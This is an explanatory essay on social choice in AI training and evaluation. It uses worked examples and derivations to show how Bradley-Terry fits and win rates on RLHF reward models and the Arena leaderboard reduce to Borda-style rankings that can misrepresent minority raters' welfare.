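# Are win rates a defensible welfare measure when raters disagree?

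## Pairwise comparisons, scores and welfare

In a pairwise comparison, a person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies use these choices to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. Some raters are paid, while others are members of the public who typed the prompt themselves.

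Pairwise comparisons usually produce one number per model, either a win rate or a score computed from wins. Developers and buyers tend to read a higher number as a sign that a model serves people better. That is a claim about welfare, meaning how well off people are. The claim is fairly safe if all raters want the same thing. When they want different things, adding up their picks also determines whose wishes prevail, and it is far from obvious that it does this well.

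### Training on comparisons

The standard technique for training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), RLHF is appealing because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. RLHF starts from a language model that already produces fluent text. Raters compare pairs of responses (if they rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs). The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward score. Then the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

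Fitting requires some assumption about how scores relate to picks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option one score *s*, where an option can be a single response or a whole AI system, and it makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores under which the recorded picks come out most probable, which amounts to minimising

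$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})}\right)$$

A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and a great deal when the loser scores higher. Because the reward model is a neural network rather than a lookup table, it also scores prompts and responses that no rater saw. The developer relies on it to extend the judgements of a sample of raters to everyone who will use the product.

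The final adjustment maximises the average reward score minus λ times a measure of how far the new model has drifted from the old one. In the idealised solution, the new model produces each response with a probability proportional to its old probability times *e* raised to the power (reward score / λ). Small differences in score can therefore have large effects. With λ at 0.1, scoring half a point above a rival response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 148. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow at this stage. Any bias in whose preferences the reward score reflects can grow too.

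### Ranking on comparisons

The best-known public ranking is Arena, a website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A user types a prompt, receives responses from two unnamed models and votes. The site then names the models and draws new ones for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

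Rankings from pairwise comparisons are based on win rates. An option's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A head-to-head win rate covers comparisons with one specific opponent. A mean win rate averages the head-to-head rates over a pool of opponents, so it depends on who is in the pool. Adding weak competitors to the pool can raise a model's mean win rate even if the model hasn't improved.

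Partly for that reason, Arena does not publish raw win rates as its scores. As of late 2026 it still fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with each AI model as an option, so beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one. An Arena help page says more loosely that the site ranks models "by how often they are preferred". This is close enough for most purposes, because under idealised conditions Bradley-Terry scores and mean win rates put options in the same order. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy document, says that a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the board. New and leading models get more than their share of battles, and the fit reweights the votes to compensate.

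The site corrects the basic formula in several ways. LMSYS (2024), the research group in which the site began, introduced "style control", which estimates how much answer length, headers, bold type and lists sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the rankings, includes style control. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so the site added a term to the fit for each bias.

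Correcting for left-right position removes an influence that no voter cares about, but controlling for style may remove something users want, such as a short or bulleted answer. Style control therefore depends on a judgement about which reasons for a vote should count, and that judgement cannot be derived from the votes alone.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are small. On 22 November 2026, Arena's page for software and IT questions listed 427 models. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,549 points, one point ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 22 ahead of the fifteenth model. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

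Arena's Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 for systems that carry out longer tasks, uses both votes and behavioural signals such as file downloads and retries. But Arena still ranks models by head-to-head votes elsewhere, including on a leaderboard for 3D games and simulations that opened on 24 November (Releasebot, *Arena AI Release Notes*).

Training and ranking also affect each other. Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some user feedback with model developers. Arena has trained its own reward model on millions of votes and uses it to cast proxy votes on new models before enough human votes have come in.

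### What a welfare measure has to do

Utility is a number for how good an option is for one person. Write $u_i(a)$ for the utility of option *a* to person *i*. Average utility over a population of *n* people is then

$$U(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a)$$

Philosophers also call this utilitarian welfare. It is one example of a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one number. Taking the product of the utilities is another such rule, and so is taking the lowest. (Textbooks often use the term for something slightly different. In Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter on combining preferences, a social welfare function takes in each person's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for society, with no utilities involved.)

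A welfare measure has to rank outcomes by how good they are for the people affected, while a prediction of votes only has to be right about the next vote. Most technical work on leaderboards is designed for prediction and tested on it. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared rating systems by giving each system part of two crowdsourced datasets and checking how well its rankings matched win rates in the held-out data. Arena reports that rankings from its proxy votes correlate with those from live votes at above 0.98. Both are sensible tests of whether a method forecasts votes, but neither could detect a case in which the votes themselves favor the worse option.

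Arena's founders seem to have wanted its scores both to predict wins and to reflect human satisfaction. The conference poster for *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described the scores as coefficients for "win-prediction" and named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric. Inferring satisfaction from predicted wins takes at least two further steps.

A rater's pick is evidence, but not proof, of what is good for that rater. Stanford's chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone taking Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person wants them, when the person would rather eat better but keeps giving in to habit. Raters also get tired or vote on a first impression. A pick may be no evidence at all of what is good for other people the response affects, such as the neighbours of someone asking how to build a bomb.

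The second step combines many people's choices into one number, and it would still be needed even if every choice perfectly reflected the rater's own interests. A vote shows which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Someone who finds one response slightly better casts the same single vote as someone who finds the other response useless.

### Two readings of disagreement

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons. A might be better for everybody, with raters choosing B by mistake 30% of the time. Or 70% of raters might want what A offers and 30% what B offers, and all of them would vote the same way if asked again. Given only these votes, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.85 in both cases, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them.

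The cause of the disagreement determines whether releasing A harms the 30%. If the disagreement is noise around a shared truth, they made a mistake and are better off with A, and more votes would make the answer more certain. If it reflects lasting differences in what people want, or heterogeneous preferences, they were right about their own interests and releasing A makes them worse off, however many votes are collected. Whether a win rate measures welfare is a real question only in this second case.

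Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common ground truth. Many prominent systems go further and replace the split among raters with the majority's choice before fitting a model, so a 51–49 split is treated the same as a unanimous verdict.

Careless votes can distort rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, replaced a tenth of 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes with random ones to simulate users who did not care, and two of the three models it tracked moved by five places. But raters who do care can also disagree. The researchers recruited four computer science students, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives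 and writing style separately. Agreement was poor on all five, ranging from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

Four students are a tiny sample, and low agreement alone does not prove that they wanted different things, since they might have been guessing. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to carelessness. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes carry useful information about the models and are not "noise". They also point out that a platform cannot easily filter out bad raters by looking for disagreement, because conscientious raters disagree too.

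Arena treats votes both as evidence of a response's quality and as expressions of differing preferences. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns because, it said, such votes are arbitrary and do not reflect the quality of the responses. This reasoning assumes that responses have a quality for votes to reflect. Yet Arena's description of its reward model lists among the difficulties that "different users value different qualities", and a welcome message assures newcomers that "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" Both views are reasonable, but a single score per model can accommodate only one. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the current method in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, arguing that it can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour.

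Arena's published uncertainty does not measure disagreement among users either. Next to each model's rank, Arena gives a "rank spread", the range of positions compatible with the confidence intervals around the scores. Those intervals show how precisely the votes estimate the score, and they generally narrow as votes accumulate, whether or not users agree with one another.

Having raters judge the same pair more than once would help to show whether they disagree because they are guessing or because their preferences differ. Raters who are guessing will reverse their verdicts more often than raters with settled preferences. Leaderboard data rarely allow this check, because users vote on their own prompts and two people seldom judge the same pair of responses. Any large set of votes surely contains both kinds of disagreement, in unknown proportions.

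### An example with three options

An example with 100 users and three chatbots, A, B and C, illustrates the second reading. Seventy users form a majority with the same tastes, and the other thirty form a minority. Everyone always votes for whichever chatbot is better for them, so the votes contain no noise. Utilities run from 0 to 10.

| Option | Utility to each of the 70 | Utility to each of the 30 | Average utility | Head-to-head votes | Mean win rate |
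|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 70–30 over B, 70–30 over C | 70% |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 30–70 against A, 100–0 over C | 65% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 30–70 against A, 0–100 against B | 15% |

A might be a chatbot that writes dense technical English, which the majority slightly prefers and the minority cannot follow. It beats B by 70 votes to 30 and has the highest mean win rate. But B's average utility is much higher, at 5.9 against 4.2. Moving everyone from B to A raises utility by one point for each of the 70 and lowers it by eight points for each of the 30, so the group gains 70 points and loses 240.

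The votes do not always mislead in this way. If the majority's values stay the same but A, B and C are worth 3, 5 and 4 to the minority, every user still ranks the options as before, so every vote and win rate stays the same. The averages are now 5.1 for A, 5.0 for B and 4.0 for C, and the win-rate winner is also the best option on average. No one could tell from the votes alone, even a complete and error-free set, which of the two populations had cast them.

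All the arithmetic in this example depends on the disputed assumption that utilities are comparable between people, so that a point lost by someone in the minority counts the same as a point gained by someone in the majority.

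## What a win rate measures

In the three-chatbot example, A has the highest mean win rate and also beats each rival in a head-to-head vote. Different voting rules use these two criteria to pick a winner, and an option can win under one rule but not the other.

### Different counts of the same votes

A head-to-head win rate between two options is a majority vote. With three or more options, someone has to decide how to combine the head-to-head results.

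Averaging them gives the mean win rate, and ranking by mean win rate is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century. In the textbook version, each voter ranks *m* options and gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero, so an option earns one point for every rival the voter ranks below it. The 70 majority users in the example rank the chatbots A, B, C, and the 30 minority users rank them B, C, A. So A collects 140 points, B collects 130 and C collects 30. Dividing by 200, the most any option could get, gives each chatbot's Borda score, which equals its mean win rate: 70% for A, 65% for B and 15% for C.

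The Copeland rule gives an option one point for each rival it beats by a majority, whatever the margin, so A has two points, B has one and C has none. An option that beats every rival, as A does, is a Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule always ranks it first.

The Borda count may not choose the option that beats every other by majority vote. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people ranking three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats both rivals by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green drops out, blue wins, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a defect, but it is less clear that it is one as a matter of welfare. Everyone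 ranks red first or second and two people rank blue last, so the better choice for the group depends on how much those two dislike blue.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) rewrites an option's Borda score as the share of the pool that each person likes less than that option, averaged over everyone. A mean win rate is therefore an average percentile rank, and a gap in a person's utility counts only by the number of places it spans in that person's ranking. Each majority user puts A one place above B, and each minority user puts B two places above A. A therefore wins by 70 places to 60, although the same gaps in utility total 70 points in A's favour and 240 in B's.

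Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards bland options. In the chatbot example, B is the broadly acceptable option because nobody ranks it last, but it still loses. The pool has too few options for the minority's low ranking of A to reduce A's score much.

### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

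Under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank options in the same order as mean win rates. The proof has two steps and follows Halpern and colleagues.

Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of raters who prefer option *a* to option *b*, so that $p_{ab} + p_{ba} = 1$, and write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function. Suppose every pair gets the same number of comparisons and every option has its own score, free to take any value. Fitting the model then means minimising

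$$L(s) = -\sum_{\text{pairs } \{a,b\}} \left[\, p_{ab}\log\sigma(s_a - s_b) + p_{ba}\log\sigma(s_b - s_a)\,\right]$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to *L*. The derivative of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, so the pair {*a*, *b*} contributes the following to the slope of *L* in $s_a$:

$$-p_{ab}\left[1-\sigma(s_a-s_b)\right] + p_{ba}\,\sigma(s_a-s_b) = \sigma(s_a-s_b) - p_{ab}$$

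Adding up over all of *a*'s rivals and setting the total to zero gives the first-order condition:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(s_a-s_b) = \sum_{b\neq a}p_{ab}$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the fitted model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the sum of *a*'s actual win rates. So the fit reproduces every option's mean win rate exactly.

The second step is monotonicity. Add ½ to both sides, as if each option also drew with itself. Since $\sigma(0) = ½$, the left side becomes $f(s_a)$, where

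$$f(t) = \sum_{b}\sigma(t-s_b)$$

and the sum now runs over all *m* options. This function is the same for every option, and it rises strictly with *t* because each of its terms does. The right side is ½ plus (*m* − 1) times the Borda score of *a*. A higher Borda score therefore requires a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

In the chatbot example, A's fitted score is 0.16 higher than B's, and B's is 1.66 higher than C's. The predicted win rates are therefore 54% for A over B, 86% for A over C and 84% for B over C, but the true rates are 70%, 70% and 100%. Although all three predictions are wrong, they preserve each chatbot's average win rate (70% for A, 65% for B and 15% for C), as the first-order condition requires.

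The result is far older than language models. Ernst Zermelo devised the rating method in 1929 and other authors later rediscovered it, according to *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008). Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry, who found it independently in 1952, to Ford, Daniels and Jech. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the votes, which makes the theorem a reassuring consistency check, because there is only one true order to find. Anderson and co-authors later stated it in a form close to the one above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. For RLHF, the interesting case is when this assumption fails. A developer who pools the votes of people with different tastes and fits one score per response has applied the Borda count, probably without meaning to.

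### The conditions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that the shares $p_{ab}$ are known, which would take unlimited comparisons, and that the minimum exists. A finite and unique fit requires the record of wins to be what *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) calls "strongly connected", meaning that a chain of wins leads from any option to any other. The example meets this condition even though C never beats B, because C beats A among the minority and A beats B among the majority. If the minority also preferred A to C, C would never win and its score would fall without limit. Developers avoid this by adding a small penalty on the square of each score. The penalty adds a term to the left side of the first-order condition that also rises with $s_a$, so the fitted scores still rank the options by Borda score.

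A harder condition to meet is that each option's score can be set independently. In a reward model, all responses share the parameters of one neural network, so raising the score of one response shifts others. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and co-authors on reward models that score responses with a weighted sum of fixed features. Once fitted, such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first, because other comparisons that are very numerous or involve large feature differences can determine the weights. The Borda count always ranks a unanimously preferred response higher, so a real reward model follows it only approximately.

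Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the match in a simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself for every rater. From 0.8 upwards, it was double the number for half the raters and zero for the rest. Average utility therefore rises steadily up to 1. The Borda score, however, falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the raters rank all the options above that point at the bottom. The learned scores closely matched the Borda score and departed from average utility. This is a one-dimensional toy problem, and a large reward model trained on sparse data may fit the theorem less closely.

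### How the pool of opponents changes the order

Suppose a fourth chatbot joins A, B and C, and it is so similar to C that users split evenly between the two. No one's opinion of A or B has changed. The table gives the mean win rates before and after the addition, and the rates if the new chatbot is a near-copy of B instead.

| Pool | A | B | C | Bradley-Terry leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70% | 65% | 15% | A, by 0.16 |
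| A, B, C and a near-copy of C | 70% | 77% | 27% | B, by 0.27 |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of B | 70% | 60% | 10% | A, by 0.36 |

Adding the near-copy of C moves B from second place to first. On a leaderboard with Elo-style points, A would go from 28 points ahead of B to 46 behind. This happens because the difference between A's and B's percentile ranks depends on how many places apart users rank them. Minority users rank B above A with C in between, so a second C widens the gap from two places to three. Majority users rank A just above B and put C below both, so their gap stays at one place. Multiplying each group's size by its gap gives A a lead of 70 to 60 before the copy is added and B a lead of 90 to 70 afterwards.

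With the original utilities, adding the near-copy moves the option with the higher average utility into first place, but only by luck. In the earlier variant, which has the same votes but different minority utilities, A has the highest average utility, and adding the same near-copy moves it out of first place.

If all raters had the same tastes and a single Bradley-Terry model described their votes, none of this would happen, given enough data, because the fit would correct for each opponent's strength. When tastes differ, an opponent has no single strength to correct for. For example, C is easy for B to beat but hard for A to beat.

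Even with the same head-to-head percentages, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair meets, as well as on which competitors are included. If A and B meet half as often as the other pairs, the fit puts B ahead by 0.27, the same lead as when a near-copy of C was added. In both cases, A and B each play two games against C-like opponents for every game against each other. If A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs, A leads by 0.45.

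The fit still ranks by a Borda score if a platform draws both opponents independently from a list on which some models appear more often than others, but the score weights each opponent by how often it appears. If the platform instead tends to match models of similar strength, each model faces its own mix of opponents, so the function *f* in the proof is no longer the same for every option and the second step fails. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Noothigattu and co-authors used unequal numbers of comparisons in 2020 to show that a fit can contradict a perfectly consistent set of majority verdicts.

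Pairing on Chatbot Arena was very uneven in early 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, found that the busiest models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka's share never exceeded 3.3%. It also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, compared with 47 it had officially retired. Arena's reweighting of votes can correct for how often two models have met, but it cannot supply votes for pairs that never met or change which models are on the list.

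### Near-copies in training data

Near-copies are a bigger worry for reward models than for leaderboards, because language models produce them constantly. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas. Each idea appears in many paraphrases, and the number in the dataset depends as much on the model that wrote them as on what raters want.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust if adding a response almost identical to an existing one barely changes any score. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. To illustrate, they had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original dataset, descriptions built around romance got the highest average reward. After they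 added near-copies of existing answers, descriptions built around art got the highest.

They correct for this by giving crowded responses less weight. Each response becomes a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. If three corners of a square hold responses, the middle one of the three gets a weight of 0.25 and the other two get 0.375 each. If a near-copy is then added next to one of the outer two, it and its original share a weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and the resulting scores rank responses by *weighted* mean win rate. In the chatbot example, if C and its near-copy split the weight that C had alone, B returns to 65% and A to first place. In the Paris experiment, the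 average rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same after the near-copies were added.

The proof assumes that raters' opinions change only gradually across the space and that raters compare every pair of responses many times. In practice, a generated response often appears in just one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, and acknowledge that their case study does not show how common the problem is in real data. Someone also has to choose the space and the distance measure. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the task shifts from spotting duplicates to deciding when two responses count as close.

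That decision affects whose preferences prevail. A strange response that is far from all the others gets a heavy weight, so beating it counts for a lot even if no user would ever see it. The weighted fit replaces an accidental pool of responses with a chosen one. This makes the ranking stable and easier to defend, but the ranking still reflects the order in which raters place responses, not how much utility they get from them.

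### Near-copies as lottery tickets

A company can benefit from entering near-copies of its own models on a leaderboard, even when all users agree. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a single Bradley-Terry model generates every vote, so preferences don't vary between users. Each copy still gets its own sample of votes, and the company gets credit for whichever copy does best. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

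Hays and colleagues simulated entering extra copies of a model, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores. Some models climbed seven places or more with one extra copy. Gains were larger on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had already entered the same vision model twice on the live site in March 2025. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

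Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. The platform would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model that its maker had ranked above it, so a company could no longer wait to see which copy scored highest by chance. The scheme corrects scores only within each company's own line-up, so it would not stop a near-copy of C from reordering A and B. Collecting more votes would not stop this either, because a larger sample reduces random error but does not remove a shift that comes from users wanting different things.

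### What majority labels do

Replacing split votes with the majority's choice before fitting changes the voting rule. Every $p_{ab}$ in the first-order condition becomes 1 or 0, and the right side becomes the number of majority contests that *a* wins. The monotonicity step still holds, so the fitted scores now rank options by the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove this and recommend the replacement because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first.

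Majority labels rank A first in the chatbot example, whether or not a near-copy of C joins the pool, and blue first in the colour example. The drawback is that a response that loses every contest by 49 to 51 scores no better than one that nobody ever picks.

Even with majority labels, adding a near-copy of one option can still change a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a second colour example with three voters, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so every colour has one win. If a second green enters and ties with the first, blue beats both greens and takes the lead with two wins.

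Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF already follows the Copeland rule much of the time. Paying two people to label the same pair doubles the cost, so most pairs get a single label, which is always a 1 or a 0. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many of the standard tests for voting rules.

The mathematics is right, but the "majority" in it is one rater's choice when each comparison has a single label. If 30% of users prefer B to A, a rater drawn at random will choose B 30% of the time, and the model is then fitted to a choice that most users reject. A reward model also generalises across similar prompts and responses. When it is trained on many similar comparisons with one label each, it has to fit their average, so its scores again reflect the split among raters. Real training runs probably fall between the two rules, nearer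 to Copeland where developers take explicit majority votes and nearer to Borda where they pool individual votes.

### Benchmarks with tasks in place of voters

Some benchmarks also report a mean win rate without collecting votes. They calculate the share of other models that a model outscores on each task, then average those shares over tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as an election in which the tasks are the voters. If there are no ties, the mean win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

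Win rates put results from tasks with different scoring methods on a common scale. HELM, a suite of language model tests, adopted the measure for that reason. Its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, went back to average scores, partly because a model's mean win rate depended on which other models it was compared with.

Gordienko and colleagues found that win rates have the advantage of being hard to game. They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to bring a given model to the top of the ranking. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under pairwise majority. The true numbers could be higher, because the calculation assumes that training on a task yields a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks.

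Resistance to gaming is good in a ranking but has little to do with welfare. A win rate over human votes at least averages over people who each have a stake in the outcome, whereas a win rate over tasks gives a test of logic puzzles the same weight as a test of reading comprehension, regardless of how many users need each.

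## What an averaged reward score measures

Developers average reward scores over many prompts to compare models, and they train language models to raise that average. Both uses depend on how far apart the scores are, whereas the match with the Borda count concerns only their order. If all users had the same tastes, the difference between two responses' fitted scores would be proportional to their difference in utility. When tastes differ, a score fitted to everyone's votes is not the average of the scores that would be fitted to each user's votes separately.

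### One fit for two groups

Treat A, B and C from the running example as three responses to one prompt. They are worth 6, 5 and 4 to each of the 70 majority users and 0, 8 and 4 to each of the 30 minority users. So far every user has voted for the better option without fail. Suppose instead that users sometimes slip, and that each follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

$$P_i(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(a) - u_i(b)]\big)$$

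Here β is choice sharpness, or how reliably a person picks the option with the higher utility. With β = 1 on the ten-point scale, a user picks a response worth one point more 73% of the time, and one worth four points more 98% of the time. Pooling the votes averages the two groups' curves:

$$p_{AB} = 0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-8) \approx 0.512$$

$$p_{AC} = 0.7\,\sigma(2) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.622$$

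$$p_{BC} = 0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(4) \approx 0.806$$

Fitting one Bradley-Terry score per response to these shares, with C set at zero, gives the last column of the table.

| Response | Average utility, relative to C | Fitted score, relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank A, B and C correctly but misrepresent the distances between them. In average utility, A is about a tenth of the way from C to B, while in fitted score it is more than three quarters of the way. Changing the unit would not correct this.

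The error arises because averaging people's vote probabilities gives a different result from applying the logistic curve to their average utility gap. B's average utility is 1.7 points above A's, and if that gap alone determined the votes, B would beat A 85% of the time. It wins 49%. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a large loss changes a person's vote barely more than a moderate one does. If A were 80 points worse than B for the minority instead of eight, B's pooled share would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

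Even the correct order is partly luck. A narrowly beats B head-to-head, so a fit to those two responses alone would put A ahead by 0.05. B comes first in the three-way fit because it does much better than A against C.

The earlier variant of the example showed that populations with different best options can cast the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons (votes with no record of who cast them), even with an unlimited number of them. Their proof covers users who always vote for the option they prefer. Later work extended it to users whose votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and then to any continuous model of choice.

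They also found that the ordinary fit gets the order right if, roughly, users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and equally spread for each response. The example breaks this condition because the two groups are six points apart on A but agree about C.

### When the gaps are averaged or optimised

Errors in the fitted distances between responses can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second prompt has two possible responses, D and E, and every user values D half a point above E. Because users agree, the fit estimates this gap correctly. Model X answers the two prompts with A and E, and model Y answers them with C and D. X's average reward score is 0.15 higher than Y's, but its average utility is 0.15 lower. The comparison reverses because the fit overstates A's advantage over C on the first prompt, where users disagree, and the average includes that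 error.

Using the fitted scores also changes what a model learns to produce. Take a language model that starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, and set λ, the penalty on drifting from the starting model, to 1. Training on true average utility would make the model produce B 75% of the time and A 14%. Training on the fitted scores would make it produce B 46% of the time and A 37%, so minority users would get a response that is worthless to them more than a third of the time. A smaller λ would raise B's share, but no λ would give all three responses the probabilities they get from training on true average utility.

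### Arbitrary constants and units

Even when users agree, their votes leave some properties of a reward score undetermined. Comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing any predicted vote. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. A trained reward model does output a definite level, but the votes did not determine it.

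These constants do not affect the idealised version of training, because each one multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor and then cancels. They also cancel when a developer averages the differences between two models' scores on the same prompts, but not when one model answers coding questions and the other answers medical ones. For the same reason, a higher average score on medical prompts than on coding prompts does not show that a model serves its medical users better than its coding users, and a fixed pass mark for all prompts has no clear meaning.

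Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons improve reward models significantly, especially when the responses to each prompt are similar. Their meaning for welfare is less clear, because someone who prefers a good recipe to mediocre legal advice may be judging the questions as much as the answers.

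The votes don't determine the unit of the scale either. Doubling everyone's utilities and halving β produces the same votes, so the fit can only recover the product of the two. An unknown factor shared by all prompts would not affect a ranking of models, but one that varied between prompts could. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes models that give each rater their own β because raters differ in expertise and attention. Suppose model X is one point better on a prompt whose raters have a β of 0.5, and model Y is 0.7 points better on a prompt whose raters have a β of 1. The fitted gaps are 0.5 for X and 0.7 for Y, so Y has the higher average reward although X has the higher average utility.

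Average reward scores are safest to use for measuring the difference between two models on the same prompts, when the raters are similar throughout and don't disagree much.

### Star ratings

Asking people to rate each response separately, say from 0 to 10, avoids the logistic curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on individual utilities converges to their average, even if the model has no information about who gave them. If the users in the example reported their utilities as ratings, the averages would be 4.2, 5.9 and 4.0, which have the right order and distances.

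But people use rating scales differently. Suppose the minority avoids extremes and gives A, B and C ratings of 4, 6 and 5 instead of 0, 8 and 4. The averages become 5.4 for A, 5.3 for B and 4.3 for C, so A comes first. The minority would still vote the same way in pairwise comparisons, because the order of its ratings is unchanged.

A rater who scores everything generously causes less trouble than one who uses only a narrow range of the scale. Adding two stars to every score doesn't change the ranking if the same people rate every option, but it can badly distort the ranking if different people rate different options. Pairwise comparisons remove this kind of generosity. Ratings preserve information about intensity that votes lose, but only to the extent that raters mean similar things by a star. The Bradley-Terry fit instead depends on the assumption that people with equally strong preferences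 choose equally consistently.

### Why the average is the usual target

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that, even in principle, the only summary of users' rewards that comparisons could support is an affine combination, which is a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. They group users with the same tastes into types and assume that the developer knows exactly how each type votes.

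Each type's rewards still have an arbitrary zero, because adding a constant to all of them leaves that type's votes unchanged. A well-defined target should therefore rank responses the same way whatever constants are added. Adding 10 to every minority utility in the example raises each response's average by 3, so the order stays the same. A rule that picks the response whose worst-off group does best fails this test. With the original numbers it picks B, where the lower of the two utilities is 5. After the addition it picks A, where the lower utility is 6, even though the votes are the same.

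Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild regularity conditions, requiring a stable order leads to an affine combination. Any increasing function of that combination would give the same order, so the argument determines only the ranking. They then weight all users equally because, they argue, unequal weights need a strong justification.

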